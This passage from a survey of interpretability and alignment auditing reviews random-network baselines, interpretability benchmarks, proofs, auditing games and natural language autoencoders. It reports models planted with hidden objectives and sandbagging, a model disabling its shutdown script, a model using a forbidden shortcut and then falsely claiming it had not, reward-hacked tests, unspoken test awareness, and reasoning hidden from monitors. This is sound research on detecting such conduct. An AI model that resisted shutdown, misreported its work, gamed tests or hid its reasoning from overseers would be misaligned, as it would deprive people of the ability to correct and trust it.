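Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. For comparison, they also used a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token, even when the same token appeared again.

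A language model wrote a description of each feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, though they scored somewhat worse in the smallest models. Only features from the model that received noise scored close to chance.

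The likely reason is that a random network responds similarly each time it receives the same word. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for a word such as "tasks" or "papers", and that feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. For example, one feature fired on several words about economic development. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

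Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in an untrained one, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. The same worry applies to any list of features or neurons supported mainly by another model's ability to predict when they fire.

#### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general version of this check. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of the brain seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

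The paper recommends running the same method on the real network and on B randomised versions of it, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to bring p just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

One experiment tested probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on randomised copies of BERT. Even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, so a probe can learn to count such words by itself. The probes' success is therefore poor evidence that BERT computes sentiment, though the experiment doesn't rule that out.

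The result depends on what the researchers randomise. In an experiment on whether a Pythia model represents where places are, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through the random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

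The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers have reinvented one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that these are faults in particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. It also calls the random-network test a low bar, because a trained network can pass it and still have many incompatible explanations. In that case, it recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

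### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also test a method on a system whose mechanism they already know, as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502 chip. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers built for this purpose. Each was trained with interchange interventions to implement an algorithm chosen in advance, until some of its parts behaved like the algorithm's variables and the rest had little effect. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method reports with the known one.

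*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) compares methods on shared tasks. Its results support attribution methods for finding circuits, but cast doubt on using sparse autoencoders to find variables that researchers already know are involved. This is a more serious problem for autoencoders than Heap's result, because *MIB* tests whether they find the right variables in a trained model.

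A benchmark is useful only to the extent that its networks resemble the models people care about. Networks trained to contain a tidy algorithm may be easier to analyse than networks trained without that constraint. A method that fails on InterpBench is therefore probably bad, but one that succeeds may still fail on Claude.

### Proofs, and what they cost

Ablation and patching test a circuit on a limited sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the model on all of them may stop matching when an input changes slightly. Hadad and colleagues address this with software that proves facts about neural networks. They join a network to a copy of its circuit, give both the same input, and have the software either find an input in a chosen range where the outputs differ by more than a set amount or prove that there isn't one. They did this for small image networks, where circuits found by ordinary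 sampling were much less robust than those found with the software.

Such a proof shows that a circuit gives the right outputs, but not that anyone understands it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to measure understanding. Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is without any understanding, but takes a great deal of calculation. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove nearly as much with less.

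In one study, researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. For 50, 49, 10 and 3, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all of the rest to 49.

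Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use this account to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

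The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the account leaves out. For example, the order of the numbers has a small effect on the head's attention. Setting this effect to zero barely changed the models' accuracy, so the researchers could have ignored it in an ordinary ablation study, but in a proof they had to allow for the most harmful value it could have. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a proof therefore measures both an explanation's accuracy, through the strength of the guarantee, and its simplicity, through the length of the proof.

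Running every input soon becomes impossible as models grow. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the inputs by 64, and four was the most that Gross and colleagues could manage. Proofs based on a mechanism grow more slowly, but their errors build up from layer to layer. If ε is the largest possible error after a layer, then

ε(this layer) ≤ K × ε(previous layer) + δ,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error from describing that layer imperfectly. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.01 after one layer and about 41 after twelve. The real errors might mostly cancel out, but the proof can't assume this without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason to give, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

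People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof treats each feature separately and counts any interaction between features as error. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature for each neuron in one MLP layer, the reconstruction from a crosscoder trained to reduce these interactions retained 63% of its usual performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

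The method was tested on a model that writes simple children's stories and has 33 million weights, about a quarter as many as GPT-2 small. The limit on the error was small enough to be informative for a single MLP layer, but for the whole model it was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing.

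## White-box and black-box methods on the same tasks

Researchers can compare white-box and black-box methods with an auditing game. They train a model to have hidden knowledge or an unwanted behavior, then ask investigators to identify it without telling them what it is. The people who trained the model know the answer, so they can score each attempt.

### A hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model being audited was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's team made it. The team first trained the model on documents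 about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as including chocolate in recipes and not telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Because the fourth team lacked both, we can't tell whether it failed for want of white-box access or of the training data.

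A second study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Trenton Bricken and colleagues, 2025), came closer to separating them. It replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, and failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as an indirect way to search those documents. That would be much less useful on a real model, where a bad motive might not come from any particular set of documents.

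The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried ten ways of detecting them. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbaggers, and examining the models' internals was also inconclusive. Some sparse autoencoder features related to errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the sandbaggers, but *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the results, admits that this quick search left "maybe too much room for personal interpretation." Injecting noise into the weights only sometimes restored the missing ability.

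### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, kept more things equal. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
- The hidden-instruction model follows an order written in base64, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing the order.
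- The user-gender model answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

A small language model then acted as the auditor and guessed the secret. For each kind of secret, the auditor and the test questions stayed the same, and only the extra evidence changed.

One source of white-box evidence was the logit lens, which applies the model's final table of weights to the residual stream partway through the network to show which tokens the model ranks highest at that point. An earlier study of Taboo models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found that the secret word "smile" became much more probable around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The main black-box method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

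When the questions asked for the secret directly, prefilling and a similar trick succeeded more than 90% of the time on hidden instructions and user gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. None of the methods worked well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. On ordinary questions, where the model had to use its secret, white-box evidence clearly improved the guesses in most settings. The same tools gave almost no help on the original models, which had no secret, so the evidence came from the planted knowledge.

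In their first draft, the training data for two of the models was almost all about the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations and made white-box methods look unrealistically good on Taboo. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The same flaw could affect other games of this kind.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried a different white-box tool on the same secrets. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. If v is an activation from the model under study, the oracle adds it to its own activation h at a placeholder token:

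h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

This rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. A researcher can then ask the oracle in plain English what the secret word is. Training used about a million examples in which the oracle, given only activations, had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, or predict nearby words.

With one question per secret, the oracle identified 21% of Taboo words and scored 59% on hidden instructions, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier white-box method on each task. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret, but prefilling scored far higher on hidden instructions. On a fourth task, identifying the narrow subject a model had been fine-tuned on, the oracle tied with an earlier white-box method, and both slightly outperformed black-box methods.

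### Fifty-six models with bad habits

*AuditBench* is a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave four models per behaviour.

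The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It finished by making ten predictions and won if any was right. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
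| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent often didn't use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

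The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

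These results don't show that outputs contain better evidence than activations. The best black-box tools had a helper that chose new prompts to suit the investigation, while the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle used activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. A white-box tool with a similar helper might do better. Text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents, because it could make them write similar text. This is the black-box version of the problem in Marks's game, where finding the training data was a short cut to the answer.

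Results varied between models in ways the averages don't show. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when users mentioned specific laws. The agent found this in 1 run out of 16 by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with prefilling and a helper. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features about regulation and criticism of government, so it knew what to ask about. No white-box tool helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When that model had to write users' messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the habit.

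The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two white-box methods on the practical task of detecting when a user wants to do something harmful. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't.

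The simpler method was a linear probe, which calculates w · x + b and flags the prompt if the result is high enough. Here x is a list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The other method was a probe built from one or a few sparse autoencoder features. These features are supposed to match concepts, so the team expected this probe to be unaffected by accidental patterns in the training data and to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

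The probes were tested on Gemma 2 9B with new sets of prompts and with jailbreaks they hadn't seen in training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capitals, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting dangerous words. The linear probe's AUROC on these new prompts was above 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher value than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

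Probes that used a single autoencoder feature were much worse. Those that used around 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

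The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because of an autoencoder feature for question marks. The linear probe might otherwise have learned to look for question marks, so its success may be partly due to the autoencoder. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find such problems too. They also tested probes on many datasets and found that adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly getting promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

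Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and made research on them a lower priority. They still considered autoencoders useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, since a linear probe can only detect something that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. They also thought companies could use linear probes to monitor models cheaply. The experiment included no black-box method for comparison, so it doesn't show whether another model given the same prompts would have done as well.

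### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, a method meant to combine the exploratory use of sparse autoencoders with the plain-English output of activation oracles. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a short explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from the explanation alone.

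If h is the activation, z the explanation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to lower the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

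Copies of the original model can't do this at first, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, and trained the verbaliser to turn activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. They then repeated four steps:

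1. Collect a batch of activations from the original model.
2. Have the verbaliser write explanations of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation back into an activation, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to lower the error, and make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like those with small errors.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't be calculated through a choice between separate words. It tries different outputs, and training favours those with a higher reward. The reward increases as the error decreases, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

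The reward does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

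The explanations still contain many false statements. One described a line of verse that wasn't in the text, about wearing a white jacket. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks only cover claims about the text, because there is no readable record of what the model was computing to compare the other claims with.

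#### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to Marks's game with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained their natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents using the natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without that autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's explanations then described this as a known bias of reward models.

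This is better evidence for the value of internals than the original game, because the agents couldn't search the training data. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had the invented study in its own weights, and explanations that named the study may have drawn partly on those weights instead of the activation. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the Oxford documents, search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

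#### Unspoken signs of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Claude sometimes writes that a scenario looks artificial, but it may also represent this idea without writing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

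To measure how often this happened, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any explanation clearly referred to a test. They counted 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations that users had allowed to be used in training.

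The comparison with real conversations is needed because each response is judged on 50 explanations, so even rare errors add up. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 22% of responses would be counted wrongly. The low rate in real conversations makes an error rate that high unlikely, at least on similar text. The researchers also made test prompts more realistic, which tended to lower the measured rate. When they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, the rate moved in the expected direction.

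The percentages don't measure how strongly Claude represents the possibility of a test, or exactly how often it does so. In the blackmail test, Claude's own writing showed more signs of this than the method found, probably because the method sampled only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. The team also didn't compare the method with the obvious black-box alternative of asking Claude afterwards whether the scenario was a test. They argue that Claude might work out the answer only when asked, or might not answer honestly.

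### A second black box?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser "a black box, non-mechanistic method," and Karvonen and colleagues say activation oracles offer "black-box interpretability." Both tools use white-box access to obtain activations, then pass them to another large network that nobody can fully explain.

Network A, which computes |a − b|, shows how a flawed explanation can get a perfect score. On the input (5, 3), its hidden activations are (2, 0). A verbaliser could write "the first number is larger by 2" or "the numbers are 5 and 3", and a reconstructor could recover the activations exactly from either. The second explanation adds information that isn't in the activations, since (9, 7) also produces (2, 0). Neither explains that the network will then add its two hidden units.

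The second explanation is an example of text inversion, in which a tool reconstructs the input text and answers from the reconstruction. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some common tests, descriptions of activations gave no information beyond what the describing model could get from the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists text inversion among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

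Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can get information from a model's activations that isn't in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on facts about imaginary people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Since the prompt didn't contain the answers, the oracles must have got some information from the activations. They were still wrong most of the time, and they don't indicate when they are guessing.

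Editing an explanation is a stronger test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme that it normally ended with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, Claude's instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common.

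These edits show that the explanations can identify information that affects Claude's output. But the edits don't show which earlier tokens produced that information or what later layers do with it, so the causal links that Machamer and his co-authors require are missing. There may also be no clear way to call an explanation wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a follow-up study, gives the example of an explanation about dogs when the text is a recipe. It describes the explanation as probably not a true account of the computation, but doesn't rule it out.

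### Reading what the model writes

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer takes the least compute of the alternatives. It requires no access to the model's weights and no second trained network, and another language model can check thousands of transcripts. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

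A long calculation may also depend on the text, because a network has a fixed number of layers and may need to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model has to write down a plan to carry it out, a monitor has a good chance of seeing it.

That argument is weaker when the model doesn't need the text. In the experiment with rewards for even numbers, Claude never mentioned the reward that seemed to affect its answer. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of shortcut, despite being told not to, then added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The explanations of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output didn't. Research from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 indicates that newer models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

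A plan to cheat in a transcript is still strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on tasks the model could do without writing anything.

### When internals help

Black-box methods did best when investigators could get the model to display the behaviour or reveal the secret, and many planted behaviours are easy to expose this way. Examining the model's internals was more useful when its outputs revealed little, as when it suspected a test without saying so, or when the aim was to find a common motive behind many odd habits. In Marks's game, the natural language autoencoder helped agents identify the motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to real ones, since narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

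None of the white-box tools that did well in these comparisons gave a mechanistic account. Linear probes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders extract information without describing the steps that produced or used it. Sparse autoencoders come closer because they identify candidate parts of a mechanism, but none of the successful audits required working out how those parts interacted.

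A mechanistic method did contribute to one investigation outside the games. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural language autoencoder suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still processing the question, and that its answer drew on these features more strongly than on the tool's result.

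## How much of a large model is understood

In the calculator investigation, an attribution graph helped explain the answer to a single sum. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a whole model they understand, and published estimates differ widely. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026).

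### Coverage

Both figures can be right because they are shares of different things. Cammarata counted parts that someone can describe briefly, but a model's inner workings also include how the parts affect one another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing each part, and checking the descriptions. A part with a readable label has been through the first two steps, but its description still has to be checked.

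We understand a much smaller share of a large model if we count connections instead of neurons. By inneratom's measurements, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. Each can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which gives almost 900 billion pairs. A team that had labelled 90% of the neurons and checked a million connections would have covered about 0.0001% of the pairs. This percentage understates what the team would understand, because many of the connections are probably accidental overlaps that do nothing useful. But researchers would still have to find out which ones matter, and the count leaves out attention heads.

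The two estimates also concern different models. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. testingthewaters points out that we have no idea whether Goodfire's techniques apply to the leading labs' models, whose architectures aren't public.

Both numbers are rough. Cammarata's depends on the threshold for weak activations, and Hilton's has no agreed definition of 100%.

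In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests that a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main things it does, but that its performance also depends on a great many "messy and arcane heuristics". This would make both estimates less surprising. The team thinks that interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the rest. If so, researchers could explain the main reason for many answers and still have explained very little of the network.

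### The remainder, measured in training compute

Another way to measure the gap is to replace part of a model with an explanation and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. We can then estimate how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts equally badly. This method doesn't require a list of everything in the network.

The conversion uses a scaling law. If C is the computing power used in training, a model's loss is roughly

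L = E + k / C^0.15,

where k is a constant and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. If the replacement raises the loss from L to L′, the equally weak model needs this fraction of the original compute:

((L − E) / (L′ − E))^(1/0.15).

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and E is 1.7, close to the value in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how loss falls with compute.

| Loss after the replacement | Rise in loss | Compute for an equally weak model |
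|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | none | 100% |
| 2.06 | 3% | about 30% |
| 2.12 | 6% | about 10% |
| 2.30 | 15% | about 1% |

Bushnaq's 2024 estimate for the best sparse autoencoders, a tenth to a hundredth of the compute or less, corresponds to the last two rows. The estimate was for an autoencoder at a single layer. Bushnaq pointed out that studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which could increase the loss further.

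In the replies, the researcher Leo Gao agreed that compute was the right unit and criticised a common alternative called loss recovered, which compares the increase in loss from the replacement with the increase from setting the layer to zero. If the original loss were 2.0 and zeroing the layer raised it to 10, a replacement with a loss of 2.3 would recover (10 − 2.3) / (10 − 2.0), or 96%, despite losing the equivalent of 99% of the training compute.

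Neel Nanda replied that the right scaling curve for a given model is usually hard to find. In the example, if E were 1.5 instead of 1.7, a loss of 2.06 would correspond to about 47% of the compute instead of 30%. The order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

Newer results don't give a directly comparable estimate. Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that the error in methods like sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so at least some of that error is information the model represents. For neurons, Tigges and colleagues accepted a 2.9% rise in loss when they switched off the weaker activations. On the curve above, that would be equivalent to losing about 70% of the compute. Replacing all the strong activations with written descriptions would presumably raise the loss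 further, but their simulation test replaced only one neuron at a time.

### Rare inputs

Loss is an average over ordinary text, so a model's behavior on one input in a billion barely affects it. Random tests will almost certainly miss such an input too.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers working before then might never see it misbehave, but from 2032 on, nearly every conversation could contain the trigger. Hilton argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising here than black-box methods, because they might estimate the probability of a failure nobody has observed.

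His team tried this on transformers with one to four layers. One approach searched for inputs that produced a chosen rare output, then corrected the estimate to account for the search favoring those inputs. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's logits on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare output. Gabriel Wu and Hilton reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that the search did better and that both approaches beat random sampling. The search used gradients, so it needed white-box access but no explanation of how the model worked. The models were also very small, and the rare output was a single token, which is much easier to specify than catastrophic behavior.

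### Long reasoning and agent runs

An attribution graph explains one token, but a model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens, run programs and read the results, with each step depending on what came before. This is one reason Google DeepMind's team thinks near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. Reading the neuron labels for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take roughly three days, so reading them for a run of 10,000 tokens would take about 90 years.

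Sometimes a much coarser explanation of a run is enough. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers saw in its written reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

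This is good evidence about the cause in that setting, since changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour. But it doesn't show how the network weighed the two instructions, and the finding doesn't hold for every model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

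### Claims of absence

An investigator can show that a model has a hidden aim by finding one, but ruling out hidden aims requires accounting for everything in the model that could contain one.

Suppose Network A has the extra unit h3 = ReLU(a − 100), and someone explains h1 and h2 perfectly but overlooks h3. The explanation covers two of the three hidden units. As long as a stays at or below 100, it also predicts every output and leaves no remainder. Yet the statement "this network only computes a distance" is false, because the output goes wrong once a exceeds 100. High coverage and a small remainder are therefore not enough to claim that a network lacks some behavior, since that also depends on what the unexplained part could do.

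That part doesn't always need a full explanation. If the weight from h3 to the output were 0.001 and a could never exceed 200, h3 could add at most 0.1, and an auditor could stop there without knowing what h3 was for. Gross and colleagues' proofs bound the effect of unexplained parts in this way, but such bounds have been too loose to be useful for even a small language model as a whole. A hidden aim may also be harder to identify than h3, because it could be spread across many weak effects or form only during a long run, as the model reads its own notes.

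In practice, auditors search a model and report that they found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how often the search would find a hidden aim if there were one. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. Anthropic's agents found the planted motive about 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder. If the audit detects hidden aims at that rate, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 8.6%. If it detects them 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

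### Whether full understanding is possible

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, roughly, the conjecture that people can understand the explanations that neural networks contain. They say mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true, but they don't claim to have proved it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large models can be explained in terms people can grasp. They point out that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning happens through specific, comprehensible processes. They also think researchers' aims conflict, because a description of a huge model is meant to be both detailed and short enough for a person to work with. The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce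 such a model's behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, it might also be possible to greatly simplify the model itself.

A language model probably can't be explained completely in a paragraph. The formulas for the modular-addition network fit in one only because the task has a short description. A language model has learned an enormous number of facts and patterns, and no short text could list them.

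Limiting an explanation to a paragraph is very strict, though. No engineer keeps a whole modern processor in mind. Engineers understand one by moving between levels, with a short description at each and the details written down elsewhere. Someone could similarly explain how a model retrieves facts without listing the facts. This comparison does not answer the harder part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection. Processors have convenient levels only because people designed them that way, and a trained network might have such levels only in some places.

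#### Concepts people don't have yet

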